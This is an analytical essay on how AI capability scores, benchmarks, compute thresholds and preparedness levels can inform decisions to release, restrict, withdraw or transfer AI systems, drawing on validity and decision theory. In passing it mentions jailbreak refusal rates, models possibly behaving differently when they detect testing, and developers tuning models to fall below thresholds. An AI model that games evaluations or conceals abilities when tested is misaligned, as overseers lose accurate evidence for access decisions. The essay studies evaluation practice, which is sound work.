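# Using Capability Scores That Do Not Predict Outcomes to Decide Who Gets Access to AI Systems

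## What these scores are and which decisions they inform

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided against a general release of its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that this was largely because the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers during testing. The public had never used the model, so there was no record of attacks made or prevented with it. The company based its decision on what the model could do, and gave access to a small number of partners for cyber defence.

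Whenever a powerful new system is ready, governments and AI developers must decide who may use it and for what. Most of the figures they have at that point describe ability: how much computing power went into the system, how it did on standard sets of test tasks (benchmarks), and whether it could complete a dangerous task under test conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The question is what ability scores can properly contribute to these decisions in the meantime.

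### Capability, outcome and risk

A capability is a task or function that a system can perform, together with how well it performs it under specific conditions. The same model can do more with better instructions, extra software or more computing time. An outcome is what happens in the world after an access decision, such as an attack, an accident, a cure or time saved. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates capability evaluations, which cover what a system can and cannot do, from impact evaluations, which treat the system's help as an intervention and measure its effect after deployment, typically on human subjects.

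A capability index is a number or level that summarises or serves as a proxy for what a system can do, but does not predict what will happen when people use it. Examples include a count of arithmetic operations and a label such as "High". An access decision is a choice to release a system, restrict who may use it or how, withdraw it, or transfer the system or the means to build it to someone else.

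Safety engineers make a related distinction between hazard and risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the structured arguments that developers use to show a system is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take the same definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. They prefer it to the broader definition in the general standard ISO 31000, which counts any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives as risk, including gains.

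Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software is a hazard. The risk it poses depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how often the safeguards would stop them, how many of the remaining attempts would succeed against defended targets, and how much damage each success would do. The test scores mainly help estimate whether an attempt would succeed. Two systems with identical scores can therefore carry very different risks if one requires identity checks and anyone can download the other.

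*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, and model capability as a common proxy for risk. Developers use this proxy because they can run a capability test quickly, whereas a complete model of every risk scenario is extremely difficult to build. As a result, they end up using a measurement of hazard as an estimate of risk.

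### The Iceberg Index

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), a labour economics paper, estimates how far the work that Americans do overlaps with what AI tools can do, and states the limits of its index. It matches more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills that 923 occupations require. For each occupation, it weights every skill by its importance, its prevalence and whether tools exist that can perform it, then expresses the overlap as a share of wages. The overlap came to 11.7% of wage value, about $1.2 trillion. In the computing and technology jobs where people have visibly taken up AI, the figure was 2.2%, or about $211 billion.

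Chopra and colleagues state that the index does not predict job losses, the timing of adoption or net effects on employment. They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows which places are exposed but not when the next earthquake will happen. The comparison makes the index look slightly better supported than it is, because seismologists draw such maps partly from records of past earthquakes, and the index is not based on a comparable record of lost jobs.

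The same paper also calls the index a leading indicator, which is a claim about forecasting. As evidence, it sorts US states into three tiers by exposure and again by their recorded use of Anthropic's Claude models. The tiers matched for 69% of states, where random sorting would match about a third. But the comparison used only the narrower technology-sector figure and measured use of AI, not loss of work, and the authors concede that it is correlational. A state government could sensibly use the index to choose where to look first for workers who may need retraining, but it would be wrong to read 11.7% as a forecast of layoffs.

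### Three meanings of "non-predictive"

People call a score non-predictive in three different situations, and a decision-maker should treat them differently.

Some scores, including the Iceberg Index, were never designed to forecast anything. Another example is the most widely cited measure of job exposure to AI, published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023. It estimates the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model could help a worker finish in half the time without loss of quality. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that even with regular updates, exposure scores "will always be signals, not forecasts". The OECD gives a similar warning about its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities such as language and social interaction. It says they show where AI could technically perform key tasks, but do not predict whether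 it will replace workers.

In other cases, nobody has tested whether the score predicts outcomes. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that this is usual for AI benchmarks, which researchers rarely check against the real-world results that readers assume they represent. Such scores lack evidence of predictive validity, the degree to which a score forecasts a separate outcome measured later. Predictive validity differs from construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a test could measure hacking skill perfectly without predicting how many attacks will follow.

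The remaining possibility is that somebody has checked and found the score statistically unrelated to the outcome, which would be far more damaging. An official who ranked systems by such a score would do no better than by ranking them at random, and might do worse, because the score would make the ranking seem more trustworthy than it was.

Most AI scores are non-predictive only in the weaker senses that their makers did not design them as forecasts or that nobody has tested them as forecasts. Whether they predict outcomes is therefore an open question. An untested score may turn out to be useless, and the few tests that researchers have run give mixed results.

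One such test, *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank and colleagues, 2025), compared a decade of exposure scores with unemployment risk by occupation. According to Lund and colleagues' summary, no single score predicted that risk well, and some scores moved in opposite directions. But a weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations, and it added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region already explained.

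In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether commonsense benchmarks predict how 23 language models perform on eight tasks that call for related kinds of reasoning. They fitted a statistical model on five families of language models, used it to predict the sixth, and checked whether commonsense scores added anything to model size and general test results. The scores helped consistently with only a few tasks, above all questions about characters' false beliefs and about whether a story is physically plausible. They hardly helped with sarcasm. Some task sets were small (one of the poorly predicted ones had 31 items), so noise may account for part of the failure. But if a benchmark predicts even related tests this unevenly, there is little reason to assume that it predicts attacks or cures, which are much further removed from what it measures.

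### Four families of score

The scores that inform access decisions come from quite different kinds of observation, and some involve no observation of the finished system at all.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers can estimate it before training begins, which makes it convenient for laws and export rules that need a threshold. But it measures an input to training, so it indicates ability only indirectly. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A count of training operations can miss much of this improvement.

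Combined benchmark indices merge many test results into one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does with 39 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one such method, which links benchmarks through models tested on several of them. It also warns that results often depend on the prompt, the supporting software and the computing budget, all of which may differ when people use the finished product. The combined number has the same weaknesses because it is calculated from those results.

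Other tests measure a specific dangerous skill. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data (contamination), so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests like these are more closely related to an identifiable harm than a general index is. But because Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, that test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

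The last family consists of ordered levels that people assign by judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has a level called "Critical". A model reaches this level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. No single test can determine whether a model meets this definition. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September, after further benchmarks and expert-led trials against a hardened browser and operating system, it had concluded that Astra met it. The OECD scales also use ordered levels, five on each scale, and rely on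 expert judgement where no formal test exists. Rules are easy to attach to levels, but levels give only an order, so nobody can say whether the step up to "Critical" is larger or smaller than the step below it.

### Other evidence that a decision can draw on

When deciding who gets access, developers can consider tests of safeguards as well as capability scores. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and identity checks that limit users' access to a capability. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures cover only the attacks in OpenAI's test set, and determined users will invent others.

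Uplift studies compare how well people do a task using an AI system with how well they do it using the tools they already had, such as internet search. Anthropic ran one for Mythos Preview on virology protocols. Uplift studies come closer than benchmarks to measuring outcomes because people do the work, but the participants do not have an attacker's motives, materials or patience.

Incident records are the only one of these sources that documents outcomes directly, but according to Bengio and colleagues, systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remains limited for most risks. The records also cover only systems that people have already used, while the decision is about a new one. In threat analysis, analysts start with a hypothetical attacker and work out who would want to cause the harm, what steps it would take, and which of those steps the model would make easier. They can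 also estimate marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose.

Finally, who is asking for access also matters. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, under terms that limit its use to cybersecurity. The model's scores were the same whoever used it, but these organisations were more likely than others to use it to repair flaws.

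### Release, restriction, withdrawal and transfer

Bengio and colleagues describe a range of release options. The most restrictive is to keep a model entirely private. A developer can instead offer the model through an application or an interface that other software can call, or let customers adjust it with further training. The most open option is to publish the weights, the numerical parameters the model uses to process inputs and generate answers, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer can also release a model in stages, to progressively larger groups, and look for problems at each stage.

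A developer can restrict who uses a model or what they use it for. Anthropic limited all access to Mythos Preview to chosen partners. OpenAI planned to make Astra available soon, but to let only a small group of testers use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work at first.

Withdrawal takes back access that people already have. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. The order was an export control, so it also limited transfer, which means passing a system, or the means to build one, to someone else. Theft of a model's weights would be an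 unapproved transfer.

Anthropic could switch the models off because it ran them on computers under its control. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on running it or post it elsewhere. Users can remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. Open publication also has substantial benefits. Researchers with small budgets can study and adapt the model, and people can run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to a company. But a developer that hosts its model can tighten or loosen access as outcomes come in, while the decision to publish weights has to rest on the evidence available at the time, most of which concerns capability.

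## What theory says a score can contribute without predicting outcomes

Schools place pupils and clinics assess patients using tests whose results nobody has compared with later events. Psychologists and educators have long had to justify such uses, and the validity theory that developed around them applies to capability indices with few changes. According to decision theory, however, a score with no connection at all to outcomes cannot improve a decision.

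### Validity belongs to a use of a score

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes several ways to check a test. The most direct is to compare scores with a criterion, a separate measure of what the tester wants to know. If the tester measures the criterion later, the comparison is a study of predictive validity, and the content of the test hardly matters. An employer need not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about.

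For a quality such as anxiety, however, there is no criterion that everyone accepts. Cronbach and Meehl recommend construct validation, which means working out what the quality should and should not be related to, then checking whether the scores fit. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. Scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These correlations would make sense if the test measured anxiety rather than academic ambition.

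They add a practical reason to care about what a test measures. A counsellor often has to make a forecast for a situation where nobody has tried the test, and a correlation found elsewhere is of little use without an idea of why it held. Someone deciding whether to release a new AI system is in much the same position.

Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret and use test scores, not of the test itself. The same hacking test could therefore be valid for comparing two models and invalid for forecasting next year's attacks. Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. First, a test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous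 AI development, so an official can learn little about these abilities from scores on those benchmarks. Second, something irrelevant may raise or lower the scores, as when a test-taker has seen the material before. OpenAI had this concern about Astra, which it feared had seen the answers to ExploitBench in training.

When there are too few cases, unreliable outcome data or too narrow a range of scores for a predictive study, Messick advises relying more on evidence that the test measures the right ability and that the ability is relevant to the outcome. Whoever uses the scores must still give "a compelling argument" that this evidence justifies the use. All three obstacles exist for advanced AI. There are few frontier models, incident records are patchy, and scores bunch together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer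 separated the best models well.

Some specialists prefer to separate a score's meaning from its use. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the two are incompatible concerns and that calling both validity has held the field back. Shepard (2016) replies that people design tests for a purpose and should validate them for that purpose. For access decisions, the dispute is mostly about terminology, because Cizek also wants users to defend how they use scores. On either view, a developer that has shown its test measures hacking skill must still justify using the result to decide who gets access to the model.

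### Where the chain from score to decision breaks

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, set out in 2013 what such a justification should contain. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating the maturity of AI agents, lists Kane's four steps as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows how they work:

- **Scoring** goes from what the model did to the recorded result. The attacks that the graders counted as successful must really have worked.
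- **Generalisation** goes to similar tasks that were not on the test. OpenAI's second test, with 20 newer flaws, was partly a check on this.
- **Extrapolation** goes to performance outside the test, for example against a company network with people defending it.
- **Decision** goes from that performance to an action, such as letting only a few testers use the model.

With AI, the step from extrapolation to decision also relies on an unstated claim about how a model's ability leads to outcomes. Trials against realistic targets can show that a model would be able to break into real systems, but not how much harm will follow, because that also depends on attackers, defenders and safeguards. A score that does not predict outcomes lacks evidence for this link between ability and outcome. Better tests of ability do not provide that evidence, so a decision that uses the score needs it from another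 source.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt Kane's approach to machine learning. They write an inference from a benchmark as M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that the measured scores of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the conclusion I. They say researchers should state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion until the evidence supports it.

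Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program assigns photographs to 1,000 classes. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, leading programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but the order of the programs stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which program is better, but gives much weaker support to claims about how often a program will be right. If dangerous abilities behave like image recognition, which is not a safe assumption, then a comparison ("this model is stronger than the one already on the market") is better supported than a fixed threshold.

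Following Kane, they ask that a decision rule reflect how good or bad the results of acting would be, be fair to the groups it affects, and have no worse side effects on the whole system than the alternatives. A benchmark cannot establish any of these. They also point out that a sound interpretation of a score does not justify a decision by itself, and that someone can reject the decision without refuting the interpretation. For example, two officials can agree that Claude Mythos Preview is very good at breaking into software and still disagree about who should have access to it.

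A separate study of deployment often fails to fill the gap between scores and outcomes, as Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. There may be good evidence that a model does well on legal questions and good evidence that lawyers catch errors in AI-drafted memos, but the memos may come from a different product, built on another model and used by other people. The two inferences can be combined only if the conclusion of the first is the premise of the second. Reynolds mentions sellers of legal research tools who advertised their products as free of invented material because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found such material in answers to more than 17% of queries.

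A developer can at least state in advance what evidence would link a score to outcomes. *AgentStripes* combines a score with gates, which are requirements that cap an agent's level if it fails them, however high its score. One of its hypotheses is that, among agents with the same score, those that fail a gate commit more violations under authorised attack than those that pass it. It sets 10 percentage points as the smallest difference that matters. A failed prediction would count against the scheme. Violations in these tests are closer to real-world harm than a score is, though still some distance from it.

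### How much an unrelated score is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) identifies earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Let U(a) be the value of what follows from an act a, such as releasing or restricting a system. Someone who ignores the score can do no better than pick the act with the highest expected value. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each possible score k. The theorem compares the two:

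Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ E[U(a) | k] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

The left side cannot be smaller, because a person who has seen the score can still do what they would have done without it. It is larger only if some score would lead them to choose differently.

Suppose the score is independent of every outcome that matters, whichever act the decision-maker chooses. Then E[U(a) | k] equals E[U(a)] for every score k, so the same act is best whatever the score, and the two sides are equal. Such a score cannot improve the decision, even if it measures ability perfectly. If the test costs money or delays a useful release, running it leaves the decision-maker worse off.

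A score has no value if it is independent of the outcome, but a score that nobody has tested as a forecast may be far from independent. Good's decision-maker uses their own probabilities, so a sound reason to think that an ability makes some harm more likely is enough to give the score value, even if nobody has measured how much more likely.

Past records can also make a useful score look useless. If developers lock down every model with a high score, few incidents will involve those models, and the records may show no relation between score and harm because the developers acted on the score. A score's usefulness depends on whether it adds to what the decision-maker already knows about the likely results of each option. A score that adds nothing on its own may become useful once the decision-maker also knows who is asking for access.

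In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem false as it is usually stated and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that looking at the evidence does not change the facts that the decision depends on. Capability testing can change those facts, since a published high score might attract thieves to a model's weights, and a developer that knows the test may train for it.

The statistician David Blackwell studied the related problem of how to tell whether one source of evidence is better than another. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives his main result. One signal is at least as informative as another if every decision-maker, whatever their values, can do at least as well with it. This is true exactly when someone could produce the second signal by adding random noise to the first. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953)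 shows that for a question with only two possible answers, comparing signals requires comparing only their two error rates. For a test of whether a system has some ability, these are how often the test misses the ability when the system has it and how often it reports the ability when the system lacks it.

### A worked example of ruling out harm

Rule-out use means treating a low score as evidence that a system lacks an ability needed to cause a particular harm. Anthropic and other developers run tests for this purpose.

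Suppose a certain serious harm requires ability C, and that before testing there is a 20% chance that a new system has it. The test gives a high score to 95% of systems with C and 20% of systems without it. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 have C and 800 do not. The test gives low scores to 10 systems with C and 640 without it, so a low score reduces the chance of C to about 1.5%. It gives high scores to 190 systems with C and 160 without it, so a high score raises the chance to about 54%.

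Suppose also that we know only that the harm has a 0.1% to 20% chance of happening if the system has C. Multiplying the chance of C by each end of that range gives the lowest and highest possible chance of harm. The last two rows of the table are for a weaker version of the test that catches only 60% of systems with C.

| Evidence | Chance that the system has C | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 0.02% to 4% |
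| Low score | 1.5% | 0.002% to 0.3% |
| High score | 54% | 0.05% to 11% |
| Low score, weak test | 11% | 0.01% to 2.2% |
| High score, weak test | 43% | 0.04% to 8.6% |

An official might allow release only if the chance of this harm is below 1% even on the worst assumption. Without a test, the worst case is 4%, so the official would refuse. A low score would reduce the worst case to 0.3%, and the official would then approve the release. Because the score changes the decision, it has value in Good's sense, even though nobody has compared it with a record of harm.

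A high score is much less useful. It leaves the chance of harm anywhere from 0.05% to 11%, a range that includes the official's limit. More capability testing would not help, because even certainty that the system has C would leave a range of 0.1% to 20%. The official needs evidence about safeguards, users and defences to narrow that range. A high score can justify holding a system back until that evidence arrives, but it is a poor basis for saying how dangerous the system is.

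The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The harm cannot happen without C.
- The error rates are right for this system, even though testers must estimate them on older systems whose abilities they already know.
- Systems with C that the test misses are no more dangerous than those it catches.
- The 20% limit on harm is sound and covers everyone who will use the system for as long as it is available.
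- The starting chance of C is about right. If it were 80%, as it might be a generation later, the same low score would leave a 20% chance of C, and the worst case would be 4% again.

The limit on harm matters less than the others. Even if harm were certain whenever a system had C, the chance of harm after a low score would be at most 1.5%.

*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise probabilities, such as an official who works with ranges in this way, under the plausible theories of how they should decide. Yet *Informativeness of Experiments for min max and max min Decision Rules* (2011) extends Blackwell's theorem to people who choose by the worst case. The results probably differ because of when people decide. Someone who decides beforehand what to do after each result can always plan to ignore the test, whereas someone who works out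 the worst case afresh after each result may drop a plan that was better overall. This is a good reason to write down what each score will lead to before anyone runs the test.

### Weak elicitation

A low score shows that a system did not do a task, but ruling out a capability requires evidence that it could not have done it. Messick made this point in 1975 about a dictated spelling test. A child who fails may be unable to spell, but may also be deaf, distracted or uninterested, and an examiner has to exclude those explanations before concluding that the child cannot spell. The equivalent for AI is elicitation, which means trying to draw out a system's best performance. Poor instructions, missing software tools or too little computing time can make a capable system fail. A model may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested, a possibility that Ulurmak and Kurban include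 in their survey.

The weak test in the table shows the effect. When testers catch only 60% of the systems with C, the worst case after a low score is above the official's 1% limit, so the official should say no. Weak elicitation might also produce fewer false alarms, but this hardly helps. If the false alarm rate fell from 20% to 10%, the chance of C after a low score would fall only from 11% to 10%.

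By Blackwell's criterion, the weaker test is worse for everybody, whatever they think about the benefits and dangers of AI, because a tester could imitate it by running the strong test and then randomly changing about 37% of the high scores to low and 9% of the low scores to high. The problem is hard to notice because a low score looks the same whichever test produced it. Anyone using a low score to rule out an ability therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to find it, and preferably how often the same methods found it in systems known to have it.

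### Objections to rule-out

Harm rarely depends on a single ability, which limits what a low score can establish. A criminal who cannot get a working attack program from a model might get a convincing email instead and use it to trick an employee into handing over a password. In the example, if other routes carry a 0.5% chance of harm when the system lacks C, the worst case after a low score rises from 0.3% to about 0.8%. Testers can cover more routes, but the remaining risks add up. If the risk from each of four abilities is capped at 0.3%, the total could still reach about 1.2%, which is over the official's limit. Rule-out works best when experts can show that every realistic route requires the same difficult step, so it is poorly suited to something as varied as fraud.

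Another objection is that people can add abilities after release, with new tools, better instructions or further training. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will give C to a system that lacked it, a low score leaves about an 11% chance that the system has C at some point, and the worst case is about 2.3%. This makes a low score less useful by about as much as weak elicitation does, and the remedies are similar. Testers can try the additions that users are likely to try, and a developer can require scores well below the level that would cause concern. Carro and colleagues also want evaluators to state the exact version, tools and computing budget they tested, so that others can see when a result no longer applies. A developer that hosts its model can then test again and tighten access. If the weights are published, the margin below the level of concern has to cover every improvement that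 users might ever make.

Rule-out holds up quite well against one version of the objection about numbers of users. If the harm requires C and the model lacks it, a million people who try to misuse the model will all fail for the same reason. Their chances of success are not independent, as they would have to be for a tiny chance each to make it very likely that somebody succeeds. The uncertainty is about whether the model has C, so more users cannot raise the worst-case chance that anyone succeeds above the 1.5% chance that the test missed C.

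The version about combinations is harder to answer. Users may split a task among several systems, none of which has C, and get the result that C would have given them. Testing one system at a time can miss this completely. Testers can reasonably measure what a release adds by testing the new system together with those already available, and checking whether the combination can do something that the old systems could not do together. But there are far too many combinations to try them all, and the next system to appear may complete one that nobody had considered. Rule-out therefore gives weaker assurance than the arithmetic suggests for harms that people can break into small, ordinary-looking pieces.

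### Screening

A score can also be used for screening, which means choosing which systems to examine more closely and basing the final decision on that examination. Screening requires less of the score than rule-out does. A false alarm leads to an examination and some delay, but does not by itself keep a useful product from anyone.

In the example, an agency that examined only the high scorers would examine 350 of the 1,000 systems and find 190 of the 200 that have C. If it chose 350 at random, it could expect to find 70. With the weaker test, it would examine 280 systems and find 120 that have C, compared with an expected 56 if it chose at random. An agency with few experts would therefore do much better using even a mediocre score than choosing at random, but with the weaker test it would leave 80 systems with C unexamined.

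Screening can also be checked without waiting for harm. Its criterion is what a close examination finds, which an agency can observe within weeks if it examines some of the low scorers as well. In a random tenth of them, it could expect to find about one system with C under the strong test and about eight under the weak one. If it found eight, it could infer that its testers were missing things. The check works only if the close examination uses better elicitation than the screen did, since otherwise both will miss the same systems. It also needs a fair number of systems. An agency that sees five frontier models a year should examine all of them and use screening for the much larger number of systems behind the frontier.

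### A public line

The last use depends least on how informative the score is. A public threshold lets developers know in advance which obligations they will face and lets outsiders check whether a developer has crossed it. People value this predictability even when the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

In a 1992 article, *Rules versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared two ways of writing laws. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards. Good rules take a lot of work to write, but they save people from having to work out what the law means each time. They are therefore worth writing for situations that come up often, while standards suit rare and varied ones. By that reasoning, a numerical threshold is a sensible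 way to exempt the thousands of ordinary AI systems that nobody has time to examine, but a less sensible way to decide what happens to the few most capable ones.

But a simple line wrongly restricts some systems and misses others that should be restricted. If officials restricted every high scorer in the example, they would wrongly restrict 160 systems and miss 10. A score with no relation to C that flagged the same number of systems would wrongly restrict 280 and miss 130. So a public line also needs some connection with danger, or its restrictions serve no purpose.

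How much error to accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With these numbers, the line does better than restricting every system as long as a missed system does less than 64 times as much harm as a needless restriction. That may well be true for ordinary software crime, but it may not be for a harm that could kill very large numbers of people. If it isn't, a line at this level is too permissive to be the only protection.

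A public threshold is also the use most likely to make the score unreliable. Ulurmak and Kurban build their survey around Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. A developer that knows the threshold can stop just below it or tune a model to score lower, so some systems just below the threshold will belong above it. Officials can keep the test questions secret while publishing the threshold, and can move the threshold as they learn. A law can also treat the threshold as a presumption that a developer may rebut with other evidence. This helps developers whose harmless systems are above the threshold, but does little about dangerous systems below it, because their developers have no reason to come forward.

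## How combined capability scores are built and what they measure

Most AI benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within one to three years, because by then those models score close to 100%. To compare this year's models with much older ones, researchers have to combine results from many benchmarks, even though few models have been tested on the same ones. The best-documented attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind the index, but Epoch alone controls the index itself.

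### An ability, a difficulty and a slope

The paper is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind. It adapts item response theory, a statistical method that places test-takers' ability and test difficulty on one scale. Educational testers developed the method to compare students who had sat different exams. The central equation is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

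- C is the model's ability, which Epoch publishes as the index.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals D should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast the expected score rises as ability passes the difficulty. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallow slope.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

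Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Suppose system A's ability is 140 and system B's is 150.

| System | Ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 39% | 25% |
| B | 150 | 59% | 72% |

For A on WeirdML, the calculation is 0.08 × (140 − 145.4) = −0.43, which the curve converts to 39%. For B on ARC-AGI, it is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97, which becomes 72%. The ten-point gap in ability between A and B produces a difference of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

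In practice nobody knows the abilities in advance, so they have to be calculated from the scores. A score s implies an ability of D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α. If A had been tested only on WeirdML and B only on ARC-AGI, their scores of 39% and 72% would still give abilities of about 140 and 150, so we could compare them without a shared test. This works only because other models have been tested on both benchmarks, and their scores show how the two differ in difficulty and slope. A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. The paper used least squares for this. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model, and it publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval.

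### Anchor points, missing results and moving scores

The equation does not fix the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every slope, so whoever builds the scale has to set two values. The paper gave a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calls this scale arbitrary and says a value is meaningful only in comparison with other models. A model at 150 is not 50% more capable than one at 100, just as 15°C is not 50% hotter than 10°C.

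Epoch fixes the values of the two anchor models by definition, so those values have no uncertainty. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors. If new results made GPT-5 look stronger, its value would stay at 150 and other models' values would move.

New data can also change the score of a model that nobody has retested. If a new group of models does badly on a benchmark they were expected to do well on, the estimate of that benchmark's difficulty rises, and so do the estimated abilities of older models that did well on it. Epoch expects these shifts to be slight, but they would still matter under a law with a fixed threshold, because a model could cross it without changing. A regulator could avoid this by specifying a frozen version of the index. It would also need to specify whose version, because others, including Anthropic, fit their own.

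The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of its 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method estimates each model's ability only from the benchmarks it has scores for. This is reasonable as long as the gaps are unrelated to how well the model would have done on the missing benchmarks. But developers choose which results to publish, and leaving out bad ones would raise a model's estimate. Epoch acknowledges this risk and tries to limit it by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

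The researchers also looked for signs that developers train their models for well-known tests. They estimated abilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had publicised and from benchmarks those developers had not. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the rate the paper found. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a modest effect or a single developer that trained heavily for the tests.

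A model's score also depends on how much computing it may use to answer. In data Epoch AI published soon after the index's launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 on the index without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. Its score on a set of mock math competition problems rose from 36% to 78%.

### Uncertainty at the top of the scale

The S-curve is nearly flat at both ends, so ability is hard to estimate from very high or very low scores. On ARC-AGI, a score of 95% implies an ability of about 159 and a score of 99% implies about 167. On a test of 100 questions, that difference would be four answers. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, the same four answers would move the estimate by about 21 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

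Epoch's current method assumes that scores near 0% or 100% have less random variation than scores in the middle. Scores near the extremes still measure ability less precisely, because the curve relating ability to score flattens faster than the assumed noise shrinks. By Epoch's formulas, a score of 99% measures ability about five times less precisely than a score of 50% on the same benchmark.

More hard benchmarks would help, but when nearly every model scores close to zero on a new one, the scores show that it is hard without showing how hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports much wider uncertainty in its difficulty estimates for such benchmarks, and its researchers think these estimates are probably too high.

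Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This sensibly excludes models that the available tests can hardly measure. But a new model far ahead of the others may score above 90% on most older benchmarks and so have few scores in that range. The index then gives its least precise score, or no score, to the model officials most want to understand.

### Equal steps and equal gains

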